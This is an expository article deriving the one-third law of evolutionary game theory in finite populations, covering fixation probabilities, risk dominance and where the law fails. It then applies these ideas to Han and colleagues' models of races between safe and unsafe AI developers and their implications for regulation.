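# The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Game Theory in Models of AI Development Races

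## The 2004 result: when selection favours a lone cooperator

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. Each player follows a fixed strategy and need not reason about the game. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users leave more offspring or because other players copy them. The one-third law gives the condition under which natural selection helps a single mutant take over a finite population where everyone does better by doing what most others do.

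The law dates from 2004, when Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues studied in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* how cooperation could start among players who do not cooperate. From 2019 onwards, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and other researchers applied the same finite-population methods to races between developers of artificial intelligence, to ask whether developers who take safety precautions can compete with rivals who skip them. The first of these race models uses the 2004 paper's formula for a mutant's chance of taking over, but it applies a different test, risk dominance, to the outcome.

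### The puzzle of the first cooperator

The standard model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Nowak and colleagues' example, two cooperators earn 3 each (the reward) and two defectors earn 1 each (the punishment). If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 (the temptation) and the cooperator earns 0 (the sucker's payoff). In a single encounter, a player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

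When the same two players meet for many rounds, a player can make cooperation conditional. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. A tit-for-tat player who meets someone who always defects loses the first round, and from then on both defect. Call tit-for-tat A and always-defect B. Four payoffs describe the game between them, and the letters a, b, c and d stand for these four from here on. Over ten rounds they come to:

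| | Against tit-for-tat (A) | Against always-defect (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (A) earns | a = 30 | b = 9 |
| Always-defect (B) earns | c = 14 | d = 10 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so this is a coordination game (a > c and d > b). Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat scores 30 and defection scores 14. Against a defector, defection scores 10 and tit-for-tat scores 9.

Now suppose that the population is infinitely large and that a share x of it plays A. An A player earns ax + b(1 − x) on average, and a B player earns cx + d(1 − x). The two are equal at the share

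x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d),

the invasion barrier. Above it A earns more and spreads until everyone plays A. Below it A earns less and disappears. Ten rounds put the barrier at 1/17, or about 6 per cent, which looks low, but a single mutant in an infinite population has a share of zero. It faces almost nothing but defectors, earns 9 where they earn 10, and dies out. The same would happen with a thousand rounds.

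Biologists had therefore looked for an extra mechanism that could start cooperation. Several cooperators might arise at once and get past the barrier together, or they might cluster in space and so meet each other more often than by chance. Nowak and colleagues instead dropped the assumption of an infinite population.

### A population of fixed size

Their model is a version of the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. The population has N players. At each step one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces a random member of the population, so the number of A players can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same.

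Fitness depends on payoff through a parameter w between 0 and 1, the intensity of selection:

fitness = 1 − w + w × (average payoff).

At w = 0 the game has no effect on reproduction, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. w cancels out of the equations for an infinite population, but in a finite population it determines how much reproduction depends on payoff and how much on chance.

With i players of A, each A player has i − 1 others of its own kind to play against and N − i of the other kind. The average payoffs are

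A: [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1)

B: [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).

Nobody plays against themselves, hence the −1 in both lines. It is negligible in a large population and decisive in a very small one.

Without new mutations, the process can end only with everyone playing A or everyone playing B. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a population starting with a single A player ends with everyone playing A. The natural benchmark for ρ is the fixation probability of a neutral mutant, whose strategy doesn't affect its success. If all N players are equally fit, each has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the entire later population, so a neutral mutant has a fixation probability of 1/N. Selection favours A replacing B if ρ is greater than 1/N and opposes it if ρ is less than 1/N.

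*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004), a companion paper by the same four people, distinguishes invasion from replacement. Selection favours A invading B if a lone A player has a higher fitness than the B players around it. This concerns only the first step, whereas replacement concerns the whole path from one A player to N. In a coordination game with a large population, selection always opposes invasion because d > b, but it can still favour replacement, which is the 2004 result.

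### Deriving the law

The exact fixation probability depends on the chance that the number of A players, i, falls by one divided by the chance that it rises by one. It rises when an A player reproduces and its offspring replaces a B player, and it falls when the reverse happens. Both events need one player of each kind, and there are i(N − i) such pairs, so this factor cancels in the division. This leaves the ratio of fitnesses, r(i) = g(i)/f(i), where f(i) is the fitness of an A player and g(i) that of a B player.

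Let φ(i) be the chance that A takes over when it already has i players. This chance has to equal its own average over the next step, which gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = r(i) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Each additional A player therefore raises the chance of a takeover by r(i) times as much as the previous one did. The first increment is φ(1) − φ(0), which is ρ itself, because φ(0) = 0. All N increments together must add up to 1, because φ(N) = 1. Hence

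ρ = 1 / [1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)···r(N − 1)].

This formula is exact for any payoffs and any w. If every r(i) is 1, the terms in the bracket sum to N and ρ equals the neutral value, 1/N. Otherwise the formula is hard to interpret, because finding when ρ exceeds 1/N means solving polynomials of order N.

It becomes manageable when selection is weak. A result holds under weak selection if it holds to first order in w as w approaches zero, a definition that *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) takes from Nowak and colleagues. The payoff gap D(i) is the average payoff of A minus that of B when i players use A. For small w, r(i) is close to 1 − wD(i), and a product of several r's is close to 1 minus w times the sum of their gaps. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) work through this expansion line by line in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*.

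The step that matters for the law is a piece of counting. D(1) occurs in every one of the N − 1 products in the bracket. D(2) occurs in all but the first, and in general D(i) occurs in N − i of them. So the bracket is approximately

N − w × [(N − 1)D(1) + (N − 2)D(2) + … + 1 × D(N − 1)],

and ρ exceeds 1/N if the weighted sum of payoff gaps is positive. The gap at the very start, where the lone mutant does badly, carries the greatest weight. The gap at the end, with one B player left, counts only once. But the early losses need not outweigh everything that comes later, and in a coordination game the later gaps are gains.

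The rest is arithmetic. Putting the average payoffs into D(i) and adding up turns the weighted sum into N/6 times a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) − c(N + 1) − d(2N − 4). Under weak selection, then, selection favours A replacing B if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For N = 2 this reduces to b > c, which makes sense, since with two players the only question is who does better when A meets B. For large N one can divide by N and drop what vanishes, which leaves

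a + 2b > c + 2d.

The inequality can be rearranged as a − c > 2(d − b). In a coordination game, this means that A's payoff advantage over B among A players must be more than twice its disadvantage among B players. Since x* is (d − b) divided by the sum of (a − c) and (d − b), the condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3. In a large population under weak selection, selection therefore favours a single A mutant replacing B if the invasion barrier x* is below one third. The proof does little to explain why the threshold is one third. *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) later gave an intuitive interpretation of the weights N − i.

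The derivation assumes nothing specific to cooperation, so the law applies to any two strategies that are each a best reply to itself. The derivation also takes w to zero before letting N grow, and the 2016 paper on the two limits shows that reversing this order can change the result of the comparison with 1/N.

### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

With the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0 and a game of n rounds on average, tit-for-tat earns a = 3n against itself and b = n − 1 against a defector. The defector earns c = n + 4 against tit-for-tat and d = n against another defector. The game is a coordination game once n is above 2; in shorter games defecting is the better reply to both strategies. The loss d − b is always 1, the price of having cooperated once with a defector, while the gain a − c is 2n − 4 and grows with every round. The barrier is therefore

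x* = 1/(2n − 3),

and it drops below one third when n passes 3. That is all a large population needs. More than three rounds between the same two players are enough for selection to favour the replacement of defectors by a lone tit-for-tat player, if selection is weak.

Smaller populations need longer games. The exact condition for n rounds and a population of N is n(2N − 4) > 6N + 3, which no number of rounds can satisfy at N = 2. A population of 3 needs more than 10.5 rounds, and a population of 4 needs more than 6.75. The smallest population that meets the condition is 4 for a ten-round game, 6 for five rounds and 10 for four rounds, while no population is large enough for three rounds.

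The ten-round game with four players is small enough to follow by hand:

| Tit-for-tat players | Tit-for-tat earns | Always-defect earns | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.33 | −2.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.67 | +3.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 23 | 14 | +9 | 1 |

A lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the three defectors, who each have one opponent out of three they can exploit. Once there are two or more tit-for-tat players, they do better than the defectors. The weighted sum is positive, −7 + 6.67 + 9 = 8.67, so selection favours tit-for-tat replacing defection. In a population of three instead of four, the payoff gaps are −3 and +5.5, with weights 2 and 1. The sum is then −0.5, so selection opposes the replacement.

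Nowak and colleagues explain that a very small population is so bad for cooperation because helping a competitor is then a serious disadvantage. In a group of three, the 5 points that a defector takes in the first round go to one of only two rivals for the next place. In a group of a hundred, the same 5 points hardly change the defectors' average payoff. The paper also finds a maximum population size when selection has a fixed strength, because selection against rare tit-for-tat players becomes too strong in a very large population. This limit disappears as w goes to zero.

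These results compare ρ with 1/N, which shrinks as the population grows, but ρ itself does not always fall. In *More can be better*, Pires and Broom (2022) examined all 24 ways of ranking four different positive payoffs, with fitness equal to payoff. They found that in the ranking a > c > d > b, which holds for tit-for-tat against always-defect, a lone mutant's chance of taking over can rise over a range of population sizes before it declines towards zero.

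### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

The result challenged a central concept of the field, the evolutionarily stable strategy. In the classical definition, B is evolutionarily stable against A if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. Selection then always removes a very small share of A players from an infinite population of B players. Always-defect easily meets this condition, which is why cooperation looked so hard to start.

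Nowak and colleagues proposed a replacement for populations of size N, under which B is stable against A if two conditions hold. Selection must oppose A invading B, so that a single A player has a lower fitness than the B players:

b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2).

And selection must oppose A replacing B, so that ρ is below 1/N. Under weak selection that is the condition of the one-third law with the sign turned round:

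a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

With more than two strategies, B has to pass both tests against each of the others. In large populations the tests become d > b and, for a coordination game, x* > 1/3, so the classical condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In the ten-round game with four players, always-defect is stable in the classical sense. It passes the first test (27 is less than 34) but fails the second, so it is not stable in the new sense.

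In small populations, a strategy can be stable without meeting the classical condition. The paper gives a game in which B dominates A, meaning that B is the better reply to both strategies. Only A is stable in populations of up to 17, both are stable from 18 to 21, and only B is stable from 22 upwards. In a second game, both strategies are stable by the classical definition, but only B is stable in populations of up to 12, both are stable from 13 to 52, and only A is stable from 53 upwards.

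An extreme example makes a good case for testing replacement as well as invasion. If A players do enormously well against each other and B players earn nothing against A, then A is almost certain to take over once a lone A mutant has become two. Under weak selection, the first change in the number of A players is about as likely to be a rise as a fall, so ρ approaches one half, however large the population. B satisfies d > b throughout, yet a single mutant has about an even chance of replacing it entirely.

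### What "favoured" means

Outside such extreme cases, a mutant that selection favours usually dies out. In the four-player example with w = 0.01, the exact formula gives tit-for-tat a fixation probability of 0.254, compared with 0.25 for a neutral mutant. Selection therefore favours tit-for-tat, but it still dies out about three times in four. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that in any finite population an advantageous mutant can go extinct and a harmful one can take over by chance.

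The benchmark is more informative about long stretches of time than about a single mutant. If each player mutates to A at a small rate u, a population of B produces Nu mutants per unit of time, and a fraction ρ of them take over. The population therefore switches to A at the rate Nρu, compared with u for a neutral strategy. In the four-player example Nρ is about 1.017, so tit-for-tat replaces defection 1.7 per cent faster than a neutral mutation would. In this sense, Nowak and colleagues are right that reciprocity can replace defection with no other mechanism, provided that mutation keeps producing tit-for-tat players.

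The margin can be larger when selection is stronger. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, put one tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors. Their game has infinitely many rounds, so the loss in the first round no longer matters and the newcomer earns as much as the defectors do. Its fixation probability was 0.013, which is 30 per cent above the neutral benchmark of 0.01 but still means failure in almost 99 cases out of 100.

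A takeover by tit-for-tat can be reversed once other strategies are available. Players in that model sometimes defect by mistake, which makes two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other, so players who always cooperate can displace them. Defectors then displace the unconditional cooperators. In the long run, the population spent 61.9 per cent of its time with everybody defecting.

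## 2004 to 2018: why the threshold is one third, and where it fails

### Where the one third comes from

The derivation gives the payoff gap D(i) a weight of N − i, and the threshold of one third follows from these weights by algebra. In 2007 Ohtsuki and colleagues explained the weights by showing that they are proportional to the time an invasion attempt spends in each state, excluding steps in which nothing changes.

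The explanation starts from a neutral mutant, because under weak selection a population changes almost as it would if payoffs had no effect. Ohtsuki and colleagues count only the steps of the Moran process at which an A player replaces a B player or a B player replaces an A player, because payoff differences don't matter when a player replaces another of the same type.

Starting from one A player, a neutral population reaches j A players with probability 1/j. Once there, it makes an average of 2j(N − j)/N effective steps from that state, counting all returns. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of effective steps from state j, 2(N − j)/N, which is proportional to N − j. In a population of ten, this comes to 1.8 steps with one A player present, 1 step with five and 0.2 with nine. States with few A players account for most of the steps because most attempts to take over fail early,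 but the few that succeed have to pass through every state.

Adding up each player's opponents over all the effective steps gives the number of encounters in an average invasion attempt. Apart from a common factor of (N − 1)/3, they are:

| | With A players | With B players |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters of an A player | N − 2 | 2N − 1 |
| Encounters of a B player | N + 1 | 2N − 4 |

The encounter counts are the four coefficients in the weak-selection condition for a population of size N, so the condition compares the average payoffs of A and B over an invasion attempt. In the ten-round game with four players, a tit-for-tat player has 2 encounters with other tit-for-tat players and 7 with defectors, and earns 13.7 on average. A defector has 5 encounters with tit-for-tat players and 4 with other defectors, and earns 12.2 on average.

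In a large population, both types meet B players twice as often as A players, so the comparison is between a + 2b and c + 2d. In terms of the share x of A players, the weights N − i become the density 2(1 − x), whose mean is 1/3. Since the payoffs are linear in x, the average payoff gap over this density equals the gap at x = 1/3. The law thus compares the payoffs of A and B when A makes up one third of the population, where A earns more exactly when the invasion barrier is below one third.

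Ohtsuki and colleagues see a practical use for the law in experiments. Measuring a fixation probability directly would take roughly as many experiments as there are individuals in the population, whereas one could measure a trait's success at a share of one third in a single large population. If payoffs are not linear in x, the payoff gap at one third is no longer enough, and the condition is instead that the average of the gap from x = 0 to x = 1, weighted by 1 − x, is positive.

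### Risk dominance and the middle range

The one-third law compares A with a neutral mutant. Another test compares the two strategies with each other: A is risk-dominant if a single A player is likelier to take over a population of B than a single B player is to take over a population of A. The AI race models use this second test. Write ρ(A) and ρ(B) for the two fixation probabilities. Their ratio is

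ρ(B)/ρ(A) = r(1)r(2)···r(N − 1),

where r(i) is again the chance that the number of A players falls by one divided by the chance that it rises by one. Each state occurs once in this product, so under weak selection every payoff gap has the same weight. The reason is a symmetry. A lone B mutant starts from the opposite end, so the gap D(i) has a weight of i for its success instead of N − i, and the two weights add up to N in every state.

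A is therefore risk-dominant if the plain sum of the payoff gaps is positive, which means

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

For large N this becomes a + b > c + d, or x* < 1/2 in a coordination game. This matches the older economic concept of risk dominance, where a strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. The one-third law is stricter, since A must be the better reply to an opponent who plays A with probability one third.

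The two tests answer different questions. If mutations are rare, a population spends long periods with everyone playing A or everyone playing B, and Traulsen and Hauert point out that it spends more time at A if ρ(A) is greater than ρ(B). This can be the case even if both probabilities are below 1/N. B's own invasion barrier is 1 − x*, so selection favours B replacing A only if x* is above 2/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3 selection opposes both replacements, yet one of the strategies is risk-dominant except at exactly 1/2. For large populations and weak selection, the possibilities are as follows, with the last column applying them to tit-for-tat (A) against always-defect (B) at the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0:

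| Barrier x* | A replacing B | B replacing A | Risk-dominant | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Favoured | Opposed | A | More than 3 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Opposed | Opposed | A | 2.5 to 3 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Opposed | Opposed | B | 2.25 to 2.5 |
| Above 2/3 | Opposed | Favoured | B | 2 to 2.25 |

With an average of 2.8 rounds, for example, tit-for-tat is risk-dominant, but a lone tit-for-tat player is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

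### Imitation and strong selection

In models of social behaviour, strategies usually spread by imitation instead of reproduction. A common choice is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics. At each step, chance picks a player and a role model. The player copies the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β × (role model's payoff − player's payoff)]).

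At β = 0, a player copies a role model with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. When β is large, players almost always copy role models who are more successful than they are and almost never copy those who are less successful.

The rule makes the mathematics simple, because r(i) is exactly exp[−βD(i)]. The product of all the r(i) then turns into a sum in the exponent:

ρ(A)/ρ(B) = exp[β × (D(1) + D(2) + … + D(N − 1))].

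The sign of the sum decides which strategy is risk-dominant, and β only determines by how much. As Traulsen and Hauert note, the link between fixation and risk dominance therefore holds at any intensity of selection under this rule. The comparison with 1/N has no such property. In the ten-round game with four players, the payoff gaps are −2.33, 3.33 and 9, which add up to 10, and the exact formula gives:

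| β | Tit-for-tat takes over | Always-defect takes over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.283 | 0.104 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.000004 | 22,000 |

At β = 1, tit-for-tat is risk-dominant by a very large margin, but a lone tit-for-tat mutant's chance of taking over has dropped to about a third of the neutral value. Its initial disadvantage of 2.33 now makes it very likely to disappear at the first change in the population. When selection is strong and the population is large, a lone cooperator among defectors fares even worse, which risk dominance does not show.

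### How general the law is

Under weak selection, the Fermi rule leads to the same one-third law as the Moran process, since exp[−βD(i)] is close to 1 − βD(i). *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) showed that the law holds for every imitation rule in which equally successful players sometimes copy each other and a small payoff difference has a first-order effect on the probability of copying. It also holds for every Moran process in which payoff has a first-order effect on fitness. A steeper copying or fitness function has the same effect as a higher intensity of selection and does not change the threshold.

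Imhof and Nowak showed in 2006 that the law also holds in the Wright–Fisher process, where all N players die at once and the next generation draws its parents at random in proportion to their fitness. The number of A players can then jump from any value to any other. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the expected number of effective steps is about 4(N − j)/N. This is twice the number in the Moran process for every j, so the proportions are the same and players still meet B twice as often as A.

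Lessard and Ladret (2007) proved the law for a much larger class of models, those whose family trees approach Kingman's coalescent when the population is large. The coalescent is the standard random family tree of a neutral population, in which the ancestors of a sample, traced back in time, merge two at a time until one remains. Wu and colleagues describe the class as essentially covering populations in which reproductive success does not differ too much between types.

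*Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) gave two proofs based on such family trees. One follows Ladret and Lessard's method and derives the effect of weak selection from averages in the neutral process. The other adds branches to the tree wherever selection could have changed who reproduced. A line splits in two for the part of A's advantage that is independent of x, and in three for the part that depends on x, because the outcome then also depends on the strategy of a third player. Both proofs start with a small share of A players rather than a single one. They show that the increase in A's fixation probability, relative to this share, is proportional to the payoff gap at x = 1/3.

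### Selection that is too strong for the population size

All these results require the product Nw to be small, not just w, so selection must be weak relative to the population size. Taylor and colleagues give an example with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2, d = 2 and fitness equal to payoff. The barrier is 2/9, well below one third, but selection favours A replacing B only in populations of 10 to 76. The weak-selection condition would put the lower limit just above 6 and set no upper limit.

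The upper limit exists because a mutant's descendants have to pass through about x*N states against selection, and this number grows with the population. Under the Fermi rule, the formula for 1/ρ contains a term that grows roughly as exp[βNx*(d − b)/2]. The neutral value 1/N falls more slowly than this term grows, so for any fixed β, the fixation probability of a strategy with a barrier drops below 1/N once N is large enough.

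Very small populations are also bad for cooperation, so cooperators do best at intermediate sizes. For many choices of payoffs and w, Nowak and colleagues found a middle range of population sizes in which tit-for-tat's fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, worked out the two extremes. If w goes to zero before N grows, ρ(A) is approximately 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d), and the one-third law follows. If N grows first, A is never favoured over a neutral mutant when b < d, which is true of every coordination game, however low the barrier. The condition for risk dominance is a + b > c + d in both cases. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) treats one third as the critical share when random variation is very large.

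Ohtsuki and colleagues argue that, for small w, the highest barrier at which selection favours a mutant falls steadily from one third towards zero as Nw grows. In this setting, x* < 1/3 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a mutant to be favoured. How weak selection is among people is an empirical question. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that some aspects of weak selection appear in how people change their strategies in games.

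### Nonlinear responses and changing population sizes

The law can also fail under arbitrarily weak selection. Wu and colleagues built an imitation rule that replaces the payoff difference in the Fermi rule with its cube, and a Moran process in which fitness is 1 + β³ × payoff³. In both, payoffs have no first-order effect, so the weighted sum of payoff gaps no longer determines whether ρ exceeds 1/N.

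For the cubic imitation rule, the relevant quantity is the weighted sum of the cubed gaps. Cubing magnifies the largest gaps, which are A's gains near the end of a takeover if the barrier is low. In a large population the sum is positive for x* below about 0.38, so A can overcome a barrier somewhat higher than one third. Such rules are rather artificial because players almost ignore small payoff differences.

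Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, considered functions in which a higher payoff can reduce fitness or the probability of being copied. If the reduction is first-order, the inequalities for the one-third law and for risk dominance both reverse.

The one-third law can also fail when the population grows. Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, simulated a single mutant in a population that starts with 100 players and grows with the square root of time. Growth itself favours neither type, and competition follows the Fermi rule. Stronger selection could increase the mutant's chances even at barriers of one third or more, whereas in a population of constant size it should reduce them whenever the barrier is above one third.

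This happens because chance matters most while the population is small. Some runs drift past the barrier early on. As the population grows, selection becomes stronger relative to chance and keeps these runs from drifting back, so more of them end in fixation. This only works at moderate growth rates, because if the population grows too fast, selection outweighs chance before the mutants have time to reach the barrier. For populations that fluctuate in size, *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that a similar rule may not hold, but this evidence is more tentative because the paper's approximation works only for barriers near one half.

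### Larger groups and structured populations

So far every game has had two players. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, review the extension to groups of k players. Let G(j) be A's payoff advantage over B for a player whose k − 1 partners include j players of A. In a large population under weak selection, selection favours A replacing B if

k × G(0) + (k − 1) × G(1) + … + 1 × G(k − 1) > 0.

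For k = 2 this is the one-third law. In larger groups the weights still decline in the same way, but the payoff gap is now a curve in x. It can cross zero up to k − 1 times, so there may be several barriers. Even when there is only one, its position no longer determines whether selection favors a strategy taking over.

Two three-player games illustrate this. In the first, an A player gains G only if both partners also play A, and otherwise loses 1. The condition is −3 − 2 + G > 0, so G must exceed 5, which means the barrier must be below 0.41. In the second, one partner playing A is enough for the gain. The condition becomes −3 + 2G + G > 0, so G must exceed 1 and the barrier must be below 0.29. The threshold therefore depends on the game, and one third has no special role. Risk dominance changes in the same way. It requires the plain sum of the G(j) to be positive, which no longer corresponds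 to a barrier below one half.

The calculation of encounters also assumes that any two players are equally likely to meet. If players interact only with their neighbours and offspring settle near their parents, A players meet each other more often than they would if pairs formed at random, so the ratio of two B opponents to one A opponent no longer applies. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the one-third law can still hold for games on graphs, but only with payoffs modified to account for the graph's structure.

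For comparing two strategies with each other, there is a more general result by Tarnita and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues take as their starting point. Under weak selection, A is more common than B in the long run if

σa + b > c + σd.

The number σ depends on the population structure, the mutation rate and the way strategies spread, but not on the payoffs. When anyone can meet anyone and mutations are rare, it is (N − 2)/N, which gives the condition for risk dominance again. A higher σ puts more weight on what players earn against others using the same strategy, which helps strategies such as tit-for-tat that do well against themselves.

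## 2019 and 2020: the AI race model and the test it uses instead

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat loses only one point to a defector, however long the game lasts. In a race, a player who is slow in the first round can lose the whole prize.

*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) proposed a research programme on competition between AI developers and included a first two-team model. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had given teams a reason to skimp on safety to finish first, but it left out how teams change their strategies over time, which evolutionary game theory was meant to add. Santos then joined the other three, and *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) set out the full model that July. The four revised it in January 2020, and the journal version appeared as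 *To Regulate or Not*.

### How the race works

Two teams compete to be the first to reach a dominant position in some field of AI, which takes W development steps. A safe team takes one step per round and pays a cost K for its precautions. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves s times as fast, with s above 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together share it. (B is the prize from here on, since the strategies in this model have their own names. K and R replace the paper's c and b, which already stand for payoffs.)

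Each round also brings a market income R, which the teams divide in proportion to their speed. With probability p_fo, an unsafe team is found out and earns nothing in that round. The last column below uses the values from the 2019 paper's main example, K = 1, R = 4, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5:

| Team and rival | Income per round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | R/2 − K | 1 |
| Safe against unsafe | (1 − p_fo)R/(s + 1) + p_fo R − K | 1.8 |
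| Unsafe against safe | (1 − p_fo)sR/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − p_fo²)R/2 | 1.5 |

Finally, unsafe development can end in a setback that wipes out everything a team has earned. The probability of a setback is p_r for a team that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for a team that is unsafe only some of the time.

A team's strategy can be always safe (AS), always unsafe (AU) or conditionally safe (CS). A CS team starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, as in tit-for-tat.

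Payoffs are averages per round, so a safe winner's prize is worth B/W per round. An unsafe winner's is worth sB/W because it arrives in fewer rounds. Speed helps a team win the race and also raises the prize's value per round. Even a slightly faster team takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so the first effect doesn't depend on how large s is.

### From takeovers to long-run shares

The population has N teams (100 in most of the examples), which meet in pairs and copy each other by the Fermi rule. Han and colleagues use the formula derived above to calculate the chance that a single mutant takes over, and they cite the 2004 paper among their sources for the formula.

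They then assume that mutations are rare. Each mutant either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so the population is nearly always uniform and moves between three states: all AS, all AU and all CS. The next mutant is equally likely to play either of the other two strategies, and the population switches to that strategy with the mutant's fixation probability. These switching probabilities define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Its stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state.

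With only AS and AU, the long-run share of AS is simply

ρ(AS) / [ρ(AS) + ρ(AU)],

where each ρ is the chance that a single mutant of that strategy takes over a population of the other. AS holds more than half of the long run if it is risk-dominant. The neutral benchmark 1/N does not appear in the expression at all. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand would leave the shares as they were and make every switch a thousand times rarer.

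### The early race and its three zones

In an early race W is small, so that B/W is much larger than anything a team earns from the market. Dropping the market income and measuring payoffs in units of B/W leaves four simple numbers. Let v = (1 − p_r)s, the speed of an unsafe team multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. With AS in the role of A and AU in the role of the second strategy, the payoffs are:

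| | Against AS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS earns | a = 1/2 | b = 0 |
| AU earns | c = v | d = v/2 |

Two safe teams finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the unsafe team takes the whole prize and the safe team gets nothing.

A population of safe teams earns more than a population of unsafe ones if a > d. This means v < 1, or

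p_r > 1 − 1/s.

AS is risk-dominant over AU if a + b > c + d. This means 1/2 > 3v/2, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

CS has the same two thresholds. After one safe round against AU it is a step behind, and it never catches up because it then moves only as fast as AU. Reciprocity therefore makes no difference to an early race, although it enabled cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after little more than three rounds.

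The two thresholds divide the possible races into three zones. For s = 1.5 they lie at 0.33 and 0.78.

In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safe development is better for the teams as a whole and prevails in the long run. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development prevails and is also better for them, since the extra speed makes up for the occasional setback. In the dilemma zone between the two, the teams would be better off if they all developed safely, but the population spends most of its time developing unsafely.

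Han and colleagues conclude that regulation should target the dilemma zone. In the other two zones, a rule that reversed the outcome would lower welfare, although measures that only bring about the better outcome sooner could still be useful. *To Regulate or Not* therefore warns against blanket regulation that ignores risk and timing.

This advice depends on the model's definition of welfare, which is the developers' average payoff and excludes users and bystanders. If the model is changed so that a setback also destroys some or all of the rival's earnings, the early thresholds stay the same, because a safe team facing an unsafe one has no prize to lose. Counting harm to people outside the race would make safety better for society at lower values of p_r, and part of the innovation zone would move into the dilemma zone.

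### The late race

When W is very large, the prize hardly matters and market income decides. Speed drops out of the comparison between an all-safe and an all-unsafe population, which now depends on R, K and the chance of being found out. Safety is collectively better if

p_r > 1 − (R − 2K)/[R(1 − p_fo²)].

CS becomes useful in this setting because one slow round out of a million barely lowers its payoff. With R = 4, K = 1, s = 1.5 and no monitoring, AS is risk-dominant over AU only when p_r is above 0.64, but CS is risk-dominant over AU once p_r is above 0.25. Safety is collectively better only when p_r is above 0.5, so between 0.25 and 0.5 conditionally safe teams keep unsafe development down even though the teams would earn more if all were unsafe.

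The July 2019 version presented the late race as the easy case, in which reciprocity keeps development safe and less effort is needed. The January 2020 revision concluded, more surprisingly, that regulators should encourage risk-taking in the late dilemma zone, for instance by monitoring less.

Without monitoring, that conclusion depends on which payoffs include the chance of a setback. When CS meets AU, it is unsafe in every round after the first, yet only AU's payoff includes that chance. If CS carried the same risk, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, equal to the collective threshold, and the zone in which safety is too common would disappear. Han and colleagues find the same threshold for CS in their variant where a setback wipes out both teams.

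### Where the 3 comes from

The 3 in the expression 1 − 1/(3s) comes from the ratio of prizes won by unsafe and safe teams, and its resemblance to the one-third law is a coincidence. Risk dominance gives both kinds of opponent equal weight, so it compares what each strategy earns in total from one race against AS and one against AU. A safe team wins half a prize from the two races together. An unsafe team wins a whole prize against AS and half a prize against AU, which is three times as much before accounting for speed and setbacks.

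At the threshold itself the invasion barrier is not one third either. For these payoffs it is

x* = v/(1 − v),

which equals one half when v = 1/3, as it must where risk dominance changes sides.

Han and colleagues do not apply the one-third law to their payoffs, but the calculation is short, and what follows is a new calculation and not a result of theirs. The law counts AU opponents twice. AS then earns a + 2b = 1/2 and AU earns c + 2d = 2v, so under weak selection and in a large population, selection favours AS replacing AU if v < 1/4, or

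p_r > 1 − 1/(4s).

For the opposite takeover, AS opponents count twice. AU earns 2c + d = 5v/2 and AS earns 2a + b = 1, so selection favours AU replacing AS if v > 2/5, or

p_r < 1 − 2/(5s).

With s = 1.5 the full picture is:

| Setback probability p_r | Barrier x* | AS replacing AU | AU replacing AS | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
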